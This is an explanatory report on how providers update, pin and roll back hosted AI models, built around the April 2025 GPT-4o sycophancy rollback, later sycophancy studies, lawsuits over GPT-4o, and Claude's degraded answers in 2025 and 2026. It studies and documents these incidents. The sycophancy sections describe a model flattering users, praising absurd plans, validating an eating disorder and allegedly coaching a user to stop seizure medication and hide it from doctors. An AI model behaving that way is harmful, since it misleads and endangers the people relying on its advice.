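# Centralized AI model updates that fix or break every user at once

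## How a provider changes a hosted model for all its users

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on servers its provider controls. People use it through an app such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. Every request goes to the provider's servers, so a change there affects all users without any of them installing anything. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. Anyone can download, run and alter them, and the developer has no control over the copies.

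A provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released two hosted models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with a bug in the image-encoding step that made them worse at understanding images. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the repair to 25 September. Customers had nothing to install, though OpenAI advised those who work with images to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected tasks. If a downloaded model had had the same bug, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version, and everyone running a copy would have had to find out about it, download it and install it.

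Some people who hold a copy of a model would not want it corrected. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain them to get past their refusals. OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. The smaller model is a 12.8-gibibyte file that runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so keeping a copy is easy.

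A copy on one's own machine has an advantage too, because it stays the same and no company can break it overnight with a bad update. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, also credits open weights with more transparency, wider testing by outsiders and a less concentrated market.

### The layers of a deployed model

What users call "the model" is a set of parts that a provider can change separately. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights. The system layer includes the provider's standing instructions, safety filters, request routing, the tools the model can use, and how much computing it may use for an answer. The surface layer is the product people use, and the same model can behave differently in a chat app than through the API.

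New weights take the longest to make because they need another round of training and testing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in roughly its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Deploying finished weights is much faster. The April 2025 update reached all users in two days, and restoring the earlier weights took about 24 hours.

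The system prompt is the instructions that the provider places before every conversation. It is plain text, so a provider can rewrite it within hours and restore the old wording just as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt late on a Sunday night and began rolling back the weights the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also list a January 2026 system prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A prompt only steers the model and doesn't change its weights. OpenAI said that the Sunday change would reduce much of the harm, but it still went ahead with the full rollback.

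A safety classifier is a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists classifiers among the things that can change while a model's identifier and weights stay fixed, but Anthropic gives no timing for such changes. The time needed probably varies widely, because adjusting the threshold for blocking a request means changing one setting, while a classifier that has learned to block the wrong things may need retraining and separate testing.

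Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. In 2025 OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October it redirected many of them to an updated GPT-5 Instant. A provider can change such a rule without retraining the model that answers. But a routing fault may affect only some requests, which makes it hard to notice, so it can last far longer than it takes to fix. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs, including a routing error, that intermittently degraded the answers of its model Claude between August and early September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had mitigations in place for all three by 12 September.

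A provider can undo a change to a model's computing budget, but it first has to notice that the change needs undoing. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer in two of its modes. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended mode, which is meant for questions that need longer reasoning. OpenAI restored the old setting on 4 February, 25 days later.

A provider can also change the product around the model, including the tools, the memory of past chats and the menu of models, in an ordinary software release. It can reverse the change in another release as long as the older code and models still run. Providers delay some changes deliberately. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from GPT-5.5, but let paying users keep it for a limited time through older models. The same day it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5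 from ChatGPT after 30 days and another model, o3, after 90.

### One update from training to rollback

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes the whole process of updating a model. The company withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

An update begins with post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI first trains the model on good example answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Staff often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them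 into a single candidate, so the combination is still untested when the next round of tests starts.

The next tests are offline, meaning no user sees the candidate yet. OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, and on tests of personality and general usefulness. Experts on its staff also talk to the candidate, which they call "vibe checks". Separate safety evaluations can block a launch. In April 2025 these mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, and the model's answers on topics like suicide and health.

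Next the provider runs an A/B test. A small number of users get the new version while the others keep the old one, and the provider compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and how people use the product. The test can only detect faults that affect these measures.

A staged rollout also starts with a small share of users, but its purpose is to limit damage, so the provider widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe one from October 2026, in which GPT-6.1 Terra reached accounts gradually. A rollout has to be slow enough for faults to become visible before everyone has the new version. In April 2025, OpenAI started a rollout on a Thursday and finished it on the Friday, and the problem was clear to the company by Sunday, when all users already had the faulty version.

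After full release, the provider monitors user feedback and its own internal signals, some of it automatically. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers, then withdrew it less than a week later because the company's monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags.

The last step, if needed, is a rollback, which returns all users to an earlier version. The April rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A rollback is possible only if the provider has kept the earlier version in working order. It changes only future answers and does not undo what people have already done with earlier advice or code.

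Rollback will not help if the earlier version has the same flaw. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes other options for a model already in use, and uses "deployment correction" to mean any restriction or withdrawal after release. The mildest corrections block particular users or cap the number of requests. Others filter outputs, remove a feature or forbid a type of use, and the most drastic is shutdown. The paper takes much of this scheme from incident response in cybersecurity, and recommends that developers prepare it in advance and name people with the authority to act.

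### Snapshots, aliases and who can choose

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that should never point to anything else. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. On 13 January 2026, for example, OpenAI moved gpt-realtime-mini, the alias for a small voice model, to a snapshot from December, so software that used the alias got the new version. A developer who preferred the old one could request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 instead, which is called pinning.

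Users can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, aliases for its older models usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release.

API customers get this choice because they build products on the model. A change in the wording or format of answers can break their software, so they need to test a new version before they switch. But Abraham and Bucknall found that only five of nine API providers documented an identifier that customers could pin. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence.

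Users of a chat app mostly get whatever model the provider serves. Some can choose from a menu, but it lists product names such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and one name can refer to several snapshots over time. None of the seven providers with a chat app in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed which dated snapshot the app was running. OpenAI offers API customers an alias, `chat-latest`, that follows the model in ChatGPT. It first appeared on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI announced a new version behind it on five later dates up to 24 November. The `chat-latest` page lists no dated version that customers can pin, and OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.

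OpenAI says that it retires little-used models from ChatGPT so that it can serve the newer ones better. With GPT-5 in 2025, it also aimed to replace a confusing range of models with one system that switches between them automatically. When it withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on the successor models. OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available to companies and universities for a limited transition period.

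Pinning holds back good updates along with bad ones. Anthropic does not alter the weights behind an existing identifier, so a flaw in them remains until the customer moves to another model or Anthropic retires the old one. Anthropic warns that even with a pinned model, the router, the classifiers and the sampling logic, which governs how the system picks each piece of text, can still change and cause small differences in behaviour.

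### Central repair and common faults

The claim that central control repairs faults faster and more completely than any alternative needs testing. The image bug of September 2026 supports it, because within three days of release OpenAI had repaired the fault for everyone who used the models. The Extended thinking error offers less support. It suggests measuring repair time from when a fault reaches users until it is gone, since a company that can reverse a setting in minutes may still need weeks to find out that it should. Repairs also vary in completeness. A new version reaches practically everyone in a chat app, but API customers who have pinned an older snapshot will not get it until they move to the new one.

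The other claim is that central control creates a monoculture, in which many users rely on the same system and so share its faults. A bad update to a hosted model affects all its users at once, including the customers of other companies whose products call the model through an alias. If people ran separate copies of different ages, the update would affect only some of them. OpenAI acknowledged something of the kind after the April 2025 rollback, when it wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

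A provider loses central control over a model when others hold copies of its weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable there. The UK AI Security Institute agrees that a developer cannot roll back an open release, but notes that stopping further downloads slows the spread and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. The weights of hosted models can also leak. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which users of a leaked model work out attacks on a different, hosted model, and its developer has to take the hosted model off the market while it builds better defences.

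A provider with full technical control of a model may still not dare to withdraw it, because too many people and products rely on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They expect the decision to get harder as models spread into sensitive uses, where a sudden shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm. They recommend arranging in advance for a less capable system or a human operator to take over if a model is withdrawn, and writing the possibility of withdrawal into customers' contracts.

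## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

Sycophancy in a language model means flattering users, or agreeing with them when the facts do not support their views. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of the incident. OpenAI did not say how many users talked to the faulty version.

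OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, patched the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and started the day-long rollback on Monday 28 April. The first users to receive the update had it for about five days, and OpenAI took three of those days to notice a problem.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. One Reddit user presented ChatGPT with a deliberately absurd plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" in a reply quoted by Willison (2025) in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on his software blog. According to the user, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the plan. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

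Some of the answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. These are all individual examples, and some users were trying to provoke a bad answer. OpenAI gave no figure for how often ordinary users got one.

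### How the training came to reward flattery

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

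An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put her savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer explains why she would probably lose the money, while a flattering one praises the idea. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. An approval signal, which estimates how likely users are to click thumbs-up, scores the candid answer 0.40 and the flattering one 0.90. The total reward is the primary score plus a weight times the approval score.

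| Invented reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary score only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Primary + 0.5 × approval | 1.00 | 1.05 | Flattering |
| Primary + 0.3 × approval | 0.92 | 0.87 | Candid |
| Primary + another change that favours agreeable answers by 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Candid |
| Primary + 0.3 × approval + the other change | 0.92 | 0.95 | Flattering |

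With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher. The ranking flips at a weight of 0.4, the candid answer's lead on the primary signal (0.20) divided by its deficit on approval (0.50). Neither a weight of 0.3 nor the other change reverses the ranking alone, but together they do. A company that tested each change separately would have approved both. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so the model can learn to flatter people in general, not only about business ideas.

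OpenAI did not publish its real signals or weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It added that memory of past chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who understood that the company had never used them as an additional reward before and who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. But OpenAI had written in its first account, a few days earlier, that it routinely used such ratings to teach its models.

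Experimental evidence suggests that people like sycophantic answers even when the answers do them no good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a live study of how people judge their conflicts with others after talking to an AI. Participants who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.06 points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the conflict, by 0.51 points. They also rated the answers 0.38 points higher in quality and were 0.51 points more inclined to come back. These estimates control for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. A company that judged the versions by ratings and return visits would have concluded that the sycophantic one was better.

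### Why testing did not stop it

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. The offline tests generally gave good results, but OpenAI later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour.

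The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the test measured ratings and preferences much like the ones that training had just rewarded. A model that learns to get more thumbs-up should also get more of them in the test, whether or not its advice has improved. A slower rollout would have had the same weakness unless OpenAI had also started to measure flattery.

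The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Some said the model "felt" slightly off and others were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable results from its tests and its users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the affair.

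The decision to release the update is easier to criticise in hindsight. The testers had not identified the problem, and a company that dropped every update someone found slightly off would release very few. But OpenAI could have delayed the release while staff worked out what was bothering the testers.

### What OpenAI promised and what it measured later

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to steer models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let more users try new versions before release. It also planned to offer several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million people. If people chose different personalities, a fault in one would affect fewer users, but all the personalities would run on the same model, so a fault in its weights would still affect everyone.

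In its second account, three days after the rollback, OpenAI said that behavioural problems, including problems with personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and considering an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published when GPT-5 was released in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores for models tested on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and might provoke a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

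OpenAI wrote and graded these tests itself. It had also used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5, so a good result on a similar test is partly to be expected. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the more serious objection that such training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. It still accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term. The A/B figures are somewhat better evidence than the offline scores because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI called them preliminary.

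In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and claims in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that responses falling short of the behaviour it wanted dropped by 65 to 80%. This figure is not comparable with the earlier scores, because a model that handles distress well can still flatter people.

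### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Independent researchers still find a lot of sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in simulated conversations. A language model played a user who sent five messages, following a plan to pressure the tested model and adapting to its replies. Another language model graded each conversation by its worst turn. A conversation failed if, for example, the tested model gave in to mere insistence or praised something more than the evidence supported.

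Failure rates across the 390 scenarios ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, failed 27.4%. Five of the eight models failed about half the scenarios or more, and about a third of the failures were severe. The automated grader agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

These rates describe difficult cases, not everyday use. The researchers made two versions of every scenario, and when only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. They also did not test GPT-4o, so their results cannot show how far models have improved since April 2025.

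Of the failures the grader cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that checks only one reply would miss most of them. OpenAI's offline test for GPT-5 has a related limitation because it uses a fixed set of messages, which can't be adapted to challenge what the model has just written.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the effect of a system prompt, which is relevant to OpenAI's Sunday-night patch. When they instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But on 110 other scenarios, which tested whether a model responds properly to what people say about their feelings and circumstances, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. The accuracy prompt typically made models ignore or misrepresent what the user had shared. A provider that pushed such a prompt to all its users could reduce flattery within hours but also make the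 model colder for everyone.

A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth did better, reducing Astra's sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making it colder than before. But the researchers had tuned this prompt by hand against their own grading rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They point out that no change to training is yet an established cure for sycophancy, and that even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

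The subject of a conversation also affects how sycophantic a model is. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares how models respond to conflicts at work and in private life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT 5.4 was in the middle and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst. Personal conflicts tended to draw more sycophantic answers than work conflicts. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found the most failures in conversations about family and friends, and the fewest in science and technology. After the April update, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, the kind of conversation in which both studies found more sycophancy.

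### Whether the rollback solved the problem

The rollback removed the April version for everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but the version that replaced it may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI's staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update. More than three months after the rollback, the latest GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's main model.

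OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, so it evidently did not consider the old weights sufficient by themselves. Willison guessed that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but the company had not confirmed this when he wrote. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score for the withdrawn version in either account, so there is no way to tell how much of the problem the rollback removed and how much existed before the update.

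GPT-4o later became the subject of a series of lawsuits. One of the first groups of plaintiffs sued on 6 November 2025 over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. They allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A California judge has joined the case with eleven others for common proceedings in San Francisco. All twelve arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update*, a notice from the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law Project.

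The lawyers' request to join the cases described eight lawsuits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and in four of those five the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding or encouraging suicide. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in early 2026 and, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), put the cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned. He did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

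The plaintiffs' complaint is broader than the April update. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), they allege a "sycophantic design" and say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without enough safety testing. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service. This could decide the product liability claims, because that law traditionally covers products, not services. In a separate case against Character Technologies, a court treated a chatbot as a product for such claims because they concerned specific design features. National Law Review regarded the question as unsettled in May 2026.

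Some of the alleged harm came well after the rollback. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, and his estate alleges that conversations with GPT-4o in the preceding weeks reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the estate's suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He allowed both suits to go ahead and did not address whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

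Eight US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has upheld these allegations, and they concern ChatGPT in general, so they are weaker evidence about the restored GPT-4o than the private suits are.

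On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed another suit. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule of about 25 days for stopping her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she took her last dose on about 10 February 2026 and died two days later. OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and the allegations are unproven. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that the company called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

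The parents say the schedule began in January 2026, more than eight months after the rollback. If they are right, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered fit for use was still giving dangerously agreeable advice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan died, although some users were strongly attached to it.

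## Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic twice needed weeks to find out why Claude was giving users worse answers, while OpenAI took three days to notice that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. In August and September 2025, the causes were three faults in the systems that run Claude. In March and April 2026, they were three changes to Claude Code, a program that reads, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. Anthropic introduced all six problems and could fix them centrally, but each affected only some requests, models or sessions, so many users saw nothing wrong while others complained.

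| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
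| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's names for its small, medium and large Claude models.

### Three faults in the servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a window of one million tokens. From 5 August its router sent some short requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4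 requests were affected.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. For some, it may have been one message among hundreds. Others were affected much more because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing rules and began to deploy the fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

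The second fault affected how the system chose words. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible token a probability at each step, and software then picks one. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. The configuration occasionally caused a token that made no sense in context to get a high probability. An answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

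Anthropic noticed part of this quickly. Willison quotes a notice in which the company said Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers for 56.5 hours, until it rolled back new serving software on 28 August. The dates match those of the corrupted output. But Sonnet 4 kept the fault until 2 September, five days after the rollback.

The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. Claude is too large for a single chip, so finding the most probable token requires comparing probabilities held on several chips. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some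 operations to more precise 32-bit numbers.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4012 and another 0.4008. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic uses, both round to about 0.4004, while a 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Steps of the calculation that use different formats can then rank different tokens first, and the most probable token can be dropped.

On 26 August Anthropic deployed new code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a different operation, a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug appeared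 or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back its code as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

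### One model name on three platforms

Customers can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic runs the model on three families of chips and aims for the same quality everywhere, but it did not achieve this in August 2025. The corrupted output and the compiler bug affected only Anthropic's own service, and the routing error affected the three platforms to very different degrees.

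| Platform | Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Repair complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 16% in the worst hour | 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | 18 September |
| Google Vertex AI | less than 0.0004% | 16 September |

Two companies using "Sonnet 4" that month could have disagreed in good faith about whether it had got worse. On Vertex AI, fewer than one request in 250,000 went to the wrong server, so a customer there who carefully tested the complaints made online would have found nothing wrong, even though the complaints were true.

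The repair also reached users of the same model at different times. Anthropic completed it on its own service and Vertex AI 12 days after first deploying it, and on Bedrock after 14 days. It gave no reason for the difference. The delay on Bedrock probably did little harm, because so few requests there were misrouted.

Anthropic announced on its status page on 9 September that the routing fault had lasted until 4 September and that a fix was in place. It finished rolling out the fix on its own service a week later. Most requests may well have been back to normal by the time of the announcement, but a customer still getting poor answers on 10 September would have had good reason to look for the fault in their own software.

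### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of 2026 were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, covers three changes that affected Claude Code, a related developer kit and an app called Cowork. The API was unaffected. Claude Code also uses the API, but the faults were in how it chose the settings, instructions and parts of the conversation to send. Customers whose own software made those choices avoided the faults.

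The first change was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, and some users found that the program seemed to freeze. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits in its own tests. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the program, and users could reverse it, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the reduction the wrong tradeoff.

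The second change contained a bug. At every turn, Claude Code sends the conversation back to the model, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. If a user returns after that, the system has to reprocess the whole conversation, which makes the user wait and counts against their allowance. On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was meant to remove the old reasoning once and then carry on as before.

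Instead it removed the old reasoning on every later turn. For example, Claude might decide to leave a file alone because another program depends on it, then edit the file on the next turn because it no longer has that reason. This is why users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. The removals also stopped the stored text from matching new requests, so the system had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

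Idle sessions, which Anthropic described as a corner case, are normal for some of its heaviest users. In a blog post that shares the postmortem's title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones. He had 11 old sessions open as he wrote.

The third change was an addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. It then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a wider set of tests. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limit. A drop on a single test is modest evidence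 of harm in everyday use, but the instruction was easy to remove, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who claimed to have found brevity instructions still in the prompt afterwards.

### Why detection took weeks

A fault that affects few requests is hard to see in an average score. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of the questions go to those servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. With *n* questions and a normal score of *p*, chance alone moves the result by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 points for 1,000 questions, so the drop would go unnoticed. Even if engineers knew the normal score exactly, they would need about 250,000 questions before the drop was twice as large as the typical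 effect of chance. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and 1,000 questions would probably be enough to detect the fault.

These numbers are invented, apart from the shares of misrouted requests. Anthropic did conclude, however, that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its tests also missed the problem because Claude can often recover from a single mistake and still complete the task. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but that does not help much when a fault affects one request in a hundred within the group.

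Overlapping faults made the complaints contradictory. In 2025 each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because it seemed routine. In 2026 the lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, Claude was still forgetful in old sessions, so users could easily have thought the repair had failed.

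Engineers also had trouble seeing what users saw. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when staff can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. In 2026, many staff were using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features instead of the public one. Even when engineers tried the public version, an internal experiment and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the caching bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

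Complaints are also hard to interpret because some people always complain. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) discusses the theory that users had got used to Claude and now noticed flaws they had once overlooked. This may explain some of the complaints, but Anthropic's postmortem shows that it cannot explain them all. In both years the company said the first reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation.

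Outright failures are much easier to detect, because a server can count its errors automatically, while its records may not distinguish a poor answer from a good one. On 16 June 2026 about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors, a smaller share than the routing fault had reached in its worst hour. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company posted a notice six minutes after the errors began, and the incident was over in about two hours.

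### The logs published by an AMD director

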